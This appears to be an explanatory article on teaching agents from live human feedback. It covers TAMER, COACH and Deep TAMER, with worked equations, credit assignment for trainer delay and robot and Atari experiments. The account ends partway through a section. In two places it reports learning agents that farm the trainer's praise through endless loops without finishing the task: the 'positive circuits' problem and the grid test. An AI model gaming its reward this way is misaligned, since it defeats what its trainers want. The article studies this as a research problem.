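# Teaching agents from images with live human reward: Deep TAMER, DQN-TAMER and Deep COACH

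## Training an agent by live human reward: TAMER and the problem of images (2008–2016)

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person teaches a computer program, called an agent, to do a task by judging its behaviour while it works. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad", and the agent adjusts its behaviour as the presses arrive. Trainers do not need to know how to program or be able to do the task themselves, as long as they can tell good behaviour from bad. Deep TAMER, DQN-TAMER and Deep COACH, three methods from 2017 to 2019, combined this kind of training with deep neural networks. All three draw on TAMER, a 2008 framework that worked on much smaller inputs.

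In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), nine people trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris. While each piece fell, the trainer could press "p" to approve of where the previous piece had landed or "n" to disapprove, press several times to make the judgement stronger, or let the move pass. The instructions asked trainers to wait until a move was complete before judging it. If the agent never did what they wanted, the instructions suggested punishing more and praising less until the wanted move appeared, then rewarding it heavily. The trainers with a background in AI competed for a prize, a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner.

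### States, actions and the deep Q-network

Reinforcement learning divides such a task into time steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s (in Tetris, the blocks on the board and the piece to place) and takes an action a (one of the possible final placements). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Ordinarily, the task supplies a number after each step, called the environment reward, such as the number of lines just cleared. The agent looks for a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible over time. Future rewards are weighted using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ.

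The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. For the best possible policy, the value of an action equals the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, or Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) on average. An agent can therefore learn Q by comparing the two sides of this equation after every step and reducing the difference.

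Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a neural network that received only the screen of an Atari game and the score. They called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its first layers are convolutional, so each slides a few small filters over the whole image to detect the same local patterns everywhere. Because the filters are reused across the image, the 16 filters of the first layer need only about 4,100 weights, even though the input, four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, contains 28,224 numbers. The last layer has one output for each action, so one pass through the network gives the values of all the actions.

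DQN also relies on experience replay. The agent stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory and trains on random samples from it, so it can reuse each step in many updates, and successive updates no longer come from nearly identical frames. A later version, from 2015, computed the right-hand side of the identity with a frozen copy of the network, called the target network. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this keeps the target from shifting with every update.

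The 2013 network outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. It trained on 10 million frames for each game, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. This takes only computer time when the reward comes from the game's score, but nobody could ask a person to supply judgements for that long.

### How TAMER learns from feedback

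TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, does not use the environment reward. Knox and Stone (2008) assumed that a trainer has a hidden function H(s, a), the feedback he or she would give to action a in state s, and that each feedback signal is a sample of this function. The agent fits a human reward model, Ĥ(s, a), to these samples and in each state takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Fitting a function to labelled examples is supervised learning, which is better understood than reinforcement learning.

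The model in these early experiments was linear. A designer first picks features, which are numbers that describe the situation. For Tetris there were 22, including the height of each column and the number of holes beneath blocks. The model represents an action by the change it makes to these features. It multiplies each change by a weight and adds the products to predict the trainer's feedback, Ĥ(s, a). When a signal h arrives, the agent computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and moves every weight by the step size times the error times the change in that feature. Suppose that all weights start at zero, the step size is 0.01, and the agent places a piece that creates two new holes. The trainer presses "bad", so h is −1 and the error is −1. The weight on holes moves to −0.02, which slightly lowers the predicted feedback for every placement that makes a hole, on any board. A single press therefore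 changes the predictions for millions of boards that neither the agent nor the trainer has seen, because the designer chose the number of holes as a feature.

When the trainer gives no signal, the agent makes no update, since the trainer may have looked away or may be content. The model Ĥ does not have to match the size of H, only rank the actions in each state as H does, because the agent uses only the ranking. Knox and Stone also did not have to add random exploration, which most reinforcement learning needs. If the agent keeps choosing a poor action, the trainer keeps punishing it until the action's predicted feedback drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer does not know of a good action or cannot tell how good it is.

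By their third game, the nine Tetris agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. The fastest comparable learner, which learned from the game's own reward, cleared about 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that search directly for a policy eventually did far better (one genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines a game) but showed no learning in their first hundred games or more. The comparison supports the claim that the agents learned quickly, though it measures speed in games rather than human effort, and the trainers had practised on two earlier runs. The agents also reached a limit early, and most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think the agent could improve. Knox and Stone suspected that the constant step size held back learning, and that a linear model of those 22 features was not expressive enough to represent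 the trainer's judgements.

They also saw a difficulty in H, which is likely to change during training because trainers expect more as the agent gets better. TAMER handles this by updating after each signal, so that recent feedback counts more. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) later introduced a different algorithm, COACH, designed to handle this change.

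### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

A TAMER agent is myopic. It chooses the action for which it expects the most feedback and ignores any feedback after that (a discount factor of 0). This would work badly for an agent that learns from a game score, since a Tetris placement that clears nothing now may set up four lines later. But a human trainer can take later consequences into account when judging an action. A trainer who sees the agent keep a column open for a long piece can press "good" immediately, so the feedback already reflects the trainer's estimate of what will follow. Knox and Stone therefore consider it unnecessary to compute a sum of predicted future feedback, as H already defines a policy.

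Adding up future feedback can also do harm, because people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that 45 of 46 trainers on two tasks gave more positive than negative feedback in total, including trainers whose Tetris agents hardly cleared a line. In a task where reaching the goal ends the episode, if some loop of moves earns a little net praise on each round, an agent that maximizes total future feedback does best to repeat the loop forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 a step is worth about 50, which may well exceed anything the trainer can offer for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

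They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took 19 trainers' reward models and had an agent maximise the reward from each under different discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 gave the worst possible result, and at 0.99, 18 did. But those trainers had taught myopic agents and may have adapted their feedback accordingly. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents online in a small grid world, and each agent used the discount factor under test from the start. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not, so the evidence against far-sighted agents is much stronger than the evidence for a discount factor of exactly zero.

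With a myopic agent, the trainer can convey which action to take in each situation but not what the goal is, and so has to micromanage. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a setting in which a far-sighted agent did learn well from human feedback. Instead of ending the episode at the goal, they sent the agent straight back to the start and kept counting the feedback, which removed its reason to avoid the goal. Such an agent could learn where the goal was, not just the route there. But its algorithm used known rules of movement to recalculate the value of every state about 40 times per move in a world of 30 states, which is infeasible when each state is an image.

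### The trainer's delay

People take time to react, so the agent may have taken another action by the time their feedback arrives. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. This hardly mattered in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so feedback could refer to any of several past actions.

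Knox and Stone dealt with this by dividing each signal among the recent steps. They assumed that a signal refers to one state and action, without knowing which, and described the delay by a probability density f, with no probability below 0.2 seconds because nobody responds faster than that. The credit weight of a past step is the probability that the signal refers to it, that is, the integral of f over the stretch of time the step occupied:

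c = ∫ f(x) dx, from the end of the step to its beginning, measured in seconds before the press.

For Mountain Car, TAMER used a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press comes exactly at the end of a step, that step covers the interval from 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press and has a credit weight of 0. The previous step, from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, overlaps the density for 0.1 of its 0.4 seconds, so its weight is 0.25. The two steps before that have weights of 0.375 each, which brings the total to 1. The agent multiplies each step's features by the step's credit weight, adds the results, and makes one update as if the sum were the features of a single action.

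The blurring did not prevent learning. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, and over the first five episodes these agents on average beat a conventional learner that had been tuned for its score over 20 episodes. After that, the two were about level. The agents trained by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the conventional learner. The delay still causes errors, because part of every signal goes to actions the trainer did not mean it for.

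### Why images break the scheme

Before 2017, TAMER always worked on a short description of the task that somebody had prepared. In Mountain Car, this was the car's position and speed. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught several behaviours to a physical robot. Its input was the distance and angle of a special marker (MIT Media Lab, *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*). In the largest study, 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum each spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The game supplied a grid of 16 by 21 tiles, but Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to about two dozen numbers describing Mario and the two most important objects near him.

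An agent learning from raw images does not have that help. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used the Atari game Bowling and gave the agent the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, for a total of 160 × 160 × 2 = 51,200 inputs. The game has four actions (do nothing, up, down, bowl), so a linear model with separate weights for each action would have 4 × 51,200 = 204,800 weights to learn, compared with 22 for Tetris. A 15-minute session typically produced on the order of 1,000 feedback signals, or about one for every 205 weights. Each signal supplies one equation, so 1,000 signals would leave at least 203,800 independent directions in the space of weights undetermined, even if the model reproduced every signal exactly.

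The count exaggerates the difficulty a little, because most of a Bowling screen never changes and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. But a linear model has a second weakness that more feedback would not fix. It gives each pixel a fixed weight and adds up the results, so one pixel's effect on the total cannot depend on another pixel. Whether to spin the ball upwards depends on the combination of where the ball is and which pins are still standing. When nine people trained the original linear TAMER on these screens for 15 minutes, the agents learned no useful policy. Warnell and colleagues blame the linear model, which is plausible, but the experiment does not separate that cause from the shortage of feedback signals.

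A convolutional network can represent such combinations, but feedback is still scarce relative to the number of parameters. The image-processing part of the network that Warnell and colleagues used has 76,035 parameters, or about 76 for every signal. Deep TAMER, and later Deep COACH, address this shortage in two ways. First, they learn the image features without the trainer. An agent that presses buttons at random can produce as many screens as needed, and an autoencoder can learn from them, without labels, to turn each screen into a short list of numbers. Only a small network then has to be trained from the feedback. Second, they keep every signal in a feedback replay buffer and reuse it many times between the trainer's button presses, which came only about once every 25 time steps in Bowling.

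## COACH and a robot trained in under two minutes (2017)

TAMER's human reward model, Ĥ(s, a), doesn't account for how the agent has behaved so far. If trainers praise a move by a clumsy agent and punish the same move by a skilled one, the model gets contradictory labels for the same input and can only average them or follow the latest. MacGlashan and colleagues called such feedback policy-dependent and tested whether people give it. They then designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from it, and used COACH to train a robot.

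### The virtual dog

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, and "Do Nothing" at zero. Trainers read in the instructions that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw what each looked like. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted path.

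MacGlashan and colleagues had scripted all three of the dog's walks, so the dog never learned anything. In the first two walks, each trainer saw bad, alright or good behaviour. In the third, every dog behaved alright, so all the trainers judged the same step to the left from the same starting cell. Trainers who had been watching a bad dog gave the step +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those who had been watching an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had been watching a good dog. The ratings from trainers of bad dogs differed significantly from those of both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

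Individual trainers varied widely, with standard deviations between 20.7 and 24.6, larger than any of the means. Among trainers of bad dogs, the median was +24, far above the mean, so some of them must have punished the step even though it was an improvement.

If feedback were a sample of a fixed function H(s, a), the three averages should have been about equal. Tiredness may explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it cannot explain why groups that had watched the same number of walks disagreed about whether to praise or punish. TAMER gives extra weight to recent feedback, but this helps only after contradictory signals have arrived, and the model then has to correct its old predictions.

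### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that trainers judge an action against what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning already had a quantity of this kind, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the action's value under the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by the probability π(s, a) that the policy chooses each action. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

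Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent already behaves well everywhere else, so these values stay fixed. While the agent almost always picks the worst action, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent almost always picks the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. A trainer who gives feedback in this way first praises the middle action for being better than the agent's usual choice, and later punishes it for being worse.

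The best action starts with an advantage of +10. When the agent chooses it 90% of the time and the worst action otherwise, V is 9 and the advantage falls to +1. The advantage reaches 0 when the agent always chooses the best action, so the trainer can gradually stop praising without announcing that training is over. MacGlashan and colleagues pointed out that professional animal trainers learn to work this way. They reward rough approximations at first, give larger rewards for larger improvements, and praise less as the animal masters the behaviour.

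The dog experiment fits the general idea better than it fits the formula. An alright dog that takes its usual step to the left is following its policy exactly, so the advantage is 0, but trainers gave −18.3. A good dog that takes the same step is getting worse, so the formula predicts the harshest feedback of all, but trainers did not give it. They may have combined a sense of improvement with a fixed standard (the instructions did ask for the fastest route), or they may have been annoyed with a dog that had ignored two rounds of scolding. The experiment shows that past behaviour can change the sign of the feedback, but not that people report advantages.

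*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this interpretation and extends it beyond human trainers to any training signal defined relative to the learner's current competence.

### The COACH update

COACH learns a policy directly, without a human reward model. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and a standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change them so that the expected total reward ρ rises fastest:

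∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a).

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, and d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. The sum increases the probability of each action in proportion to its value.

Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) leaves the result unchanged. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and multiplying all of them by the same number V(s) still gives 0. The advantage can therefore take the place of Q. The agent also does not need to compute the sum over actions, because it samples actions as it behaves. It takes an action with probability π(s, a), so dividing each update by π(s, a) keeps frequent actions from counting more simply because they are frequent. This gives an update for a single step:

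Δθ = α × A(s, a) × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate.

In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the "actor", and a second learned function, the "critic", estimates V and uses it to approximate the advantage at each step. MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and put the trainer's feedback f in place of A(s, a):

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

For example, a policy could store one preference score for each of three actions and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. All the scores start at 0, so each action starts with a probability of 33.3%. With a learning rate of 0.05, one "good" raises the chosen action's score by 0.033 and lowers the other two by 0.017, which raises its probability to 34.5%. One "bad" would instead lower it to 32.2%. If the trainer gives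 no feedback, f is 0 and the scores don't change.

The convergence result requires the feedback to equal, on average, Q(s, a) minus some number that does not depend on the action. Both Q and the advantage qualify. When this condition holds, the update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better. To give such feedback, the trainer would have to know the long-term value of every action under the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would mean being able to "peer inside" the agent, whereas a real trainer has to guess the policy from watching. If the trainer guesses badly, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

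### Reaching earlier actions

The basic update assumes that feedback arrives immediately and refers to the latest action. For live training, MacGlashan and colleagues built Real-time COACH, which accounts for the trainer's reaction time by applying each signal to what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps, d, earlier.

It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading sum of past policy gradients, so that one signal can reach several earlier actions. At every step, the algorithm shrinks the old trace e by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and adds a new term:

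e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where s and a are the state and action from d steps ago. It then changes the parameters by α × f × e. With λ = 0, only one action gets the credit. With λ close to 1, credit reaches far back. The algorithm can maintain several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses between them, either explicitly or by choosing which button to press.

The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the delay d was 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds. The buttons for +1 and −1 used a decay factor λ of 0.95, so an action 0.2 seconds before the press had full weight and one 0.8 seconds before it had about 40%. TAMER, on the same robot, spread credit evenly over actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press and gave none to older ones. A third button, worth +4, used λ = 0.9999, so an action's weight took almost four minutes to fall by half. Pressing it at the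 end of a two-minute session without a reset would reinforce even the first action at about 70% of full weight.

The convergence result covers only the basic update, not these additions. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined COACH under three kinds of feedback: the task's immediate reward, a judgement of each action as correct or incorrect, and the advantage. They found that COACH can end up with a poor policy under all three because it leaves out the discount factor and so misjudges the expected reward.

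Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, starts a new trace in each episode, does not let it fade, and multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. Each feedback signal therefore applies to all the earlier actions in the episode. Over the episode, each action receives the discounted sum of the feedback that followed it, so a trainer can judge one step at a time while the algorithm accounts for long-term effects. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges for each kind of feedback, but they assumed a trainer who never makes a mistake or changes the rule for giving feedback. They also noted behavioural evidence that human trainers do not usually give the immediate reward as feedback.

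### A test with simulated trainers

Before the robot experiments, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, the method behind DQN, in a grid of 8 by 5 cells. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same row. The six cells in between carried a penalty. A program gave one of three types of feedback. "Task" feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 on a penalty cell and 0 elsewhere. "Action" feedback added +1 for every move that matched an optimal policy. "Improvement" feedback was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback type 99 times.

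| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0; reasonable with λ = 0.9, but slower than Q-learning |
| Action | Failed, as it collected praise without finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Struggled for most of training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved in 100 episodes | Best of the three |

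Each algorithm did best with the feedback that suited its assumptions, but COACH did best across the other kinds, provided it had a trace when rewards came late. COACH's advantage under improvement feedback is partly built in, since the program computed exactly the quantity that the COACH update requires. The test also used a simplified TAMER, which added a fraction of each signal to the stored value for that action, whereas the original moves its prediction towards the signal. Under the simplified rule, praise can never lower a value, so the test could not reproduce the forgetting that TAMER showed on the robot.

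### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had a Kinect camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to drive forward, drive backward, turn clockwise, turn counterclockwise or do nothing. The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, used a Nintendo Wii controller to send +1, −1 or +4 and to pause and resume training. The tasks used a pink ball, which the trainer could move, and a fixed cylinder with an orange top.

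MacGlashan and colleagues knew which objects mattered and wrote the image processing by hand, so the robot did not learn from raw pixels. Their program first converted each camera image into two maps, one showing how much of the ball's colour appeared at each point and the other showing the same for the cylinder's colour. It added up the colour within each cell of an 8 by 8 grid, then passed each total through three functions that levelled off at different amounts, producing six maps. A ball covers more pixels when it is closer, so comparing the three outputs gives a rough idea of its distance. Finally, the program took the largest value in each window of 2 by 8 cells. If the windows stay inside the grid, that leaves 7 numbers per map, or 42 in all.

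The policy computed a linear preference score for each of the five actions from these numbers and a constant, so it had about 215 adjustable parameters. The trainer could teach the robot within seconds how to respond to a pink object on its left because the features already represented pink objects, their direction and their approximate distance. Feedback could not have taught it to respond to a green ball, which the features did not represent. Deep COACH, the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), later replaced such hand-built features with a learned encoder.

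Three of the behaviours needed only ordinary feedback:

- In push–pull, the robot approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near.
- In hide, it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a distant one.
- In ball following, it drove to the ball.

The other two used techniques from animal training. To teach the robot to alternate between the objects, the trainer first taught it to drive to the ball and then turn away, and next taught it to do the same with the cylinder alone. With both objects in place, the robot went back and forth between them. For cylinder navigation, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and pressed +4 when it arrived. The slowly fading trace applied this reward to the turning, driving and stopping that had led there, and afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

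With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours using the same settings. Each took less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. With TAMER and the same image features, it learned only the three simpler behaviours. The lure could not have worked with TAMER, which applied feedback only to actions from the previous 0.8 seconds.

These results are qualitative. MacGlashan and colleagues did not report success rates, the exact time each behaviour took or the number of attempts. Their only trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm worked and used the strategies it was designed for. Poole and Lee (2021) observed in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that the study also had no conventional reinforcement learner for comparison. The study therefore shows that one skilled person could train this robot very quickly, but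 not how much time the feedback saved.

The robot itself also has a large effect on training time, so minutes are a poor basis for comparing COACH on the TurtleBot with TAMER on Nexi. In the earlier TAMER study by Knox and colleagues, the first author spent between 4.7 and 27.3 minutes actively training Nexi on each of five behaviours. Nexi held each action for 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so it took fewer than 200 actions in 4.7 minutes, while the TurtleBot took about 3,600 in two. The 27.3-minute session also came before half a day of practice and before Knox and colleagues added an alarm for when the robot lost track of its target.

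### Why TAMER forgot

On the TurtleBot, TAMER kept forgetting what it had learned, so after teaching something new, the trainer had to repeat the feedback for older behaviour. The alternating task failed because, by the time the robot had learned about the cylinder, it had forgotten part of what to do about the ball and drifted off course on the way back.

MacGlashan and colleagues suspected the cause was that TAMER treated each signal as an example of the correct value, and they designed a case to show it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. They first showed it the ball alone and rewarded it for staying still. They did this with many rapid presses, which added up to a large signal. Next, they showed it the cylinder alone and taught it to drive forward. When they put both objects in front of it, the robot correctly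 stayed still. They rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying, because of the many rapid presses, and 4 for driving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer presses "good" once. The error is 1 − 5 = −4. If the update corrects half of this error, the prediction for staying falls to 3. Driving forward now has the highest predicted feedback, so the robot moves. The trainer meant to approve of staying, but TAMER treated the press as evidence that staying was worth less than predicted.

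This would not happen if the trainer always rewarded staying equally strongly. But people tend to praise less once an agent has learned something, and with TAMER every weaker reward lowers the prediction. Other behaviours can suffer too, since the linear model uses the same weights for many different camera images. TAMER ignores silence, but that does not help here because a single weak press still counts as feedback.

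With COACH, the same press makes the robot more likely to stay, however many presses came before it. But the trainer eventually needs to stop praising mediocre behaviour. If a detour and the shortest path both earn +1 every time, COACH's updates do not, on average, make the agent prefer the shortest path.

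## How Deep TAMER learns from screen images (2017)

Deep TAMER takes the same approach as TAMER. To make it work on Atari screens, Warnell and colleagues replaced the linear model with a neural network and trained most of it before the human trainer started. They also changed how the trainer's button presses apply to earlier actions, and they stored every press so that the agent could learn from it repeatedly.

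The network has two parts, so the human reward model becomes Ĥ(s, a) = z(f(s), a). The encoder, f, turns the screen into a short list of numbers. A much smaller network, z, often called the head, turns that list into one prediction for each action. The trainer's feedback changes only the head.

### From the screen to 100 numbers

The state s consists of the two most recent Bowling screens in greyscale, or 51,200 numbers. Using two screens shows the ball's direction as well as its position. The encoder, a convolutional network with 76,035 parameters, reduces these inputs to 100 numbers. A single fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes would need 5.12 million weights.

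Warnell and colleagues trained the encoder as half of an autoencoder. The other half, the decoder g, has the same structure in reverse and turns the 100 numbers back into two screens. Training adjusts both halves to make the output resemble the input as closely as possible, by minimising

(1/M) Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − g(f(sᵢ))‖².

M is the number of training states. For each state, the formula subtracts the reconstruction from the original, pixel by pixel, then squares the differences and adds them up. The decoder receives just the 100 numbers, so the error falls only if they contain the information needed to redraw the screen, and no one has to specify which parts of the screen matter.

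The training screens came from a simulator in which an agent acted at random. Afterwards, Warnell and colleagues dropped the decoder and kept the encoder's parameters fixed throughout the session with the trainer.

According to Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Lange and Riedmiller had already combined deep autoencoders with reinforcement learning in 2010. Their method kept updating the autoencoder and had to recompute the features of all past experience after each update, which made it impractical for anything but simple problems. Deep TAMER's encoder is frozen, so a given screen always produces the same 100 numbers and nothing needs recomputing, which helps when an agent has to learn while a person watches. Warnell and colleagues say that an ordinary laptop is enough to run Deep TAMER.

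The 15 minutes of training do not include the random play or the training of the autoencoder. Warnell and colleagues contrast Deep TAMER with a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour while the agent takes around 10 million steps in a simulator. Deep TAMER needs no simulator during the live session, but it needs images beforehand. For a robot without a simulator, somebody would have to collect the images in the real world, perhaps by letting the robot move at random.

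### What is left for the trainer to teach

The head has two hidden layers of 16 units each, followed by one output for each of the game's four actions (do nothing, up, down and bowl). Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function.

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 encoder outputs to 16 units | 1,600 | 16 | 1,616 |
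| 16 units to 16 units | 256 | 16 | 272 |
| 16 units to 4 actions | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Whole head | 1,920 | 36 | 1,956 |

The trainer's feedback therefore adjusts about 2.5% of the network's 77,991 parameters, those in the head. A linear model on the raw pixels would have 204,800 parameters, over a hundred times as many as the head.

The game ran at about 20 steps a second, so a 15-minute session had about 18,000 steps. At roughly one press every 25 steps, that makes about 720 presses, which is consistent with Warnell and colleagues' "on the order of 1,000". The head has fewer than three parameters per press, so the feedback still does not determine every weight, but the shortage of feedback is far less severe than for the linear model.

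Unlike a linear model, the hidden layers can respond to combinations of the encoder's numbers, such as those describing the ball's position and the standing pins.

Picking the action with the highest predicted feedback works for four buttons but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. *GUIDE* (2024) describes c-Deep TAMER, a version for such continuous actions. It keeps a network that predicts the trainer's feedback and adds a second network, called an actor, that produces the action.

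### Which steps a press refers to

Each step in Bowling lasts 0.05 seconds, so the agent has always moved on to a later step by the time the trainer presses a key. Trainers also tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so they typically pressed the key 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant throw or spin, a delay much longer than a person's reaction time.

Like TAMER, Deep TAMER computes each step's credit weight w by integrating f, an assumed probability density of the trainer's delay, over the time the step occupied.

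Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. The density f is then 1/3.8 per second within this range and zero outside it. A step that falls entirely within the range has a credit weight of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013. The range covers 3.8/0.05 = 76 steps, so each step gets 1/76 of the credit. (The paper also gives the lower limit as 0.28 seconds in one place, which would make it about 74 steps.)

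With this distribution, the credit weight only determines which steps a press applies to. All 76 steps get the same weight, and multiplying their errors by 1/76 has the same effect as using a smaller learning rate.

Knox and Stone had suggested another distribution for TAMER, Gamma(2.0, 0.28). If the two parameters are its shape and scale, the density is

f(t) = t e^(−t/0.28) / 0.28².

This distribution peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds, which suits a trainer who reacts to each movement as it happens. But for a throw 3 seconds before the press, the density is only about 0.00085 per second, so the step gets a credit weight of about 0.00004, roughly 1/300 of its weight under the uniform distribution. Steps more than 2 seconds before the press would together receive 0.6% of the credit, compared with 53% under the uniform distribution. Most of the credit would go to the last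 second before the press, when the throw was already over. Warnell and colleagues tried this distribution with a separate group of trainers, and it gave worse results.

### A separate label for every step

Deep TAMER compares each of the 76 predictions with the trainer's signal h separately. The loss for one step is

ℓ = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

and training tries to make the average loss as small as possible.

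Suppose the agent bowls from a good position and the trainer presses "good" 3 seconds later. The label +1 then applies to the throw, the last second of moving into position, and most of the time the ball was rolling and the pins were falling. If the head predicted feedback of 0.2 for "bowl" at the moment of the throw, the error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the loss for that step is 0.013 × (−0.8)², or about 0.008.

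The algorithm next computes how the loss would change if the prediction rose slightly. This gradient is 2 × 0.013 × (−0.8), or about −0.021. Because it is negative, raising the prediction reduces the loss, so the update adjusts the head's weights to raise it and leaves the encoder unchanged. The press provides a label only for the action the agent took at that moment, but the predictions for the other three actions may still shift because all four outputs share the same hidden units.

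TAMER would make a single prediction for the weighted blend of all the steps' features. Because its model is linear, this equals the weighted average of the separate predictions, so its loss is

[Σᵢ wᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − h]².

With a neural network, the prediction for a blend of the encoder's outputs for 76 screens can differ from the average prediction for those screens. The blend may not correspond to any possible screen.

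The choice of loss affects what the agent learns. Suppose that a "good" press, worth 1, is credited to only two steps, each with a weight of 0.5, and the model predicts 2 for one step and 0 for the other. The average prediction is 1, which matches the trainer's feedback, so TAMER changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the feedback separately, so both are wrong by 1 and the update moves both towards 1.

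In general, if m is the weighted average of the predictions and the credit weights add up to 1, then

Σᵢ wᵢ [Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − h]² = (m − h)² + Σᵢ wᵢ [Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − m]².

The first term on the right is TAMER's loss. The other term is the spread of the predictions around their average, so Deep TAMER also penalises the model for making different predictions within the range of one press.

Deep TAMER's loss fits the meaning of the credit weights better than TAMER's does. If each signal refers to exactly one step, as Knox and Stone assumed, Deep TAMER's loss is the expected squared error for the step the trainer meant. But when one badly timed spin ruins a throw, TAMER's loss may be more accurate because it allows a single step to account for the whole signal, whereas Deep TAMER gives the same label to the spin and to dozens of harmless steps around it.

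Only repeated feedback can separate the actions that earned it from the others that received the same label. Suppose the trainer approves of six throws and disapproves of four. Doing nothing while the ball rolls happens in all ten, so its average label is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. If every throw from one position was good and every throw from another was bad, the labels for "bowl" average +1 in the first position and −1 in the second. This works only if the encoder's 100 numbers differ between the two positions. It also takes several throws, so one press gives Deep TAMER less information than 76 independent labels would.

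### When presses overlap

With a press every 25 steps and each press applying to 76 steps, an average step receives labels from about three presses, and these labels can conflict. A trainer might press "bad" because the character is moving the wrong way, then press "good" shortly afterwards because it has turned around. Both presses then apply to many of the same steps.

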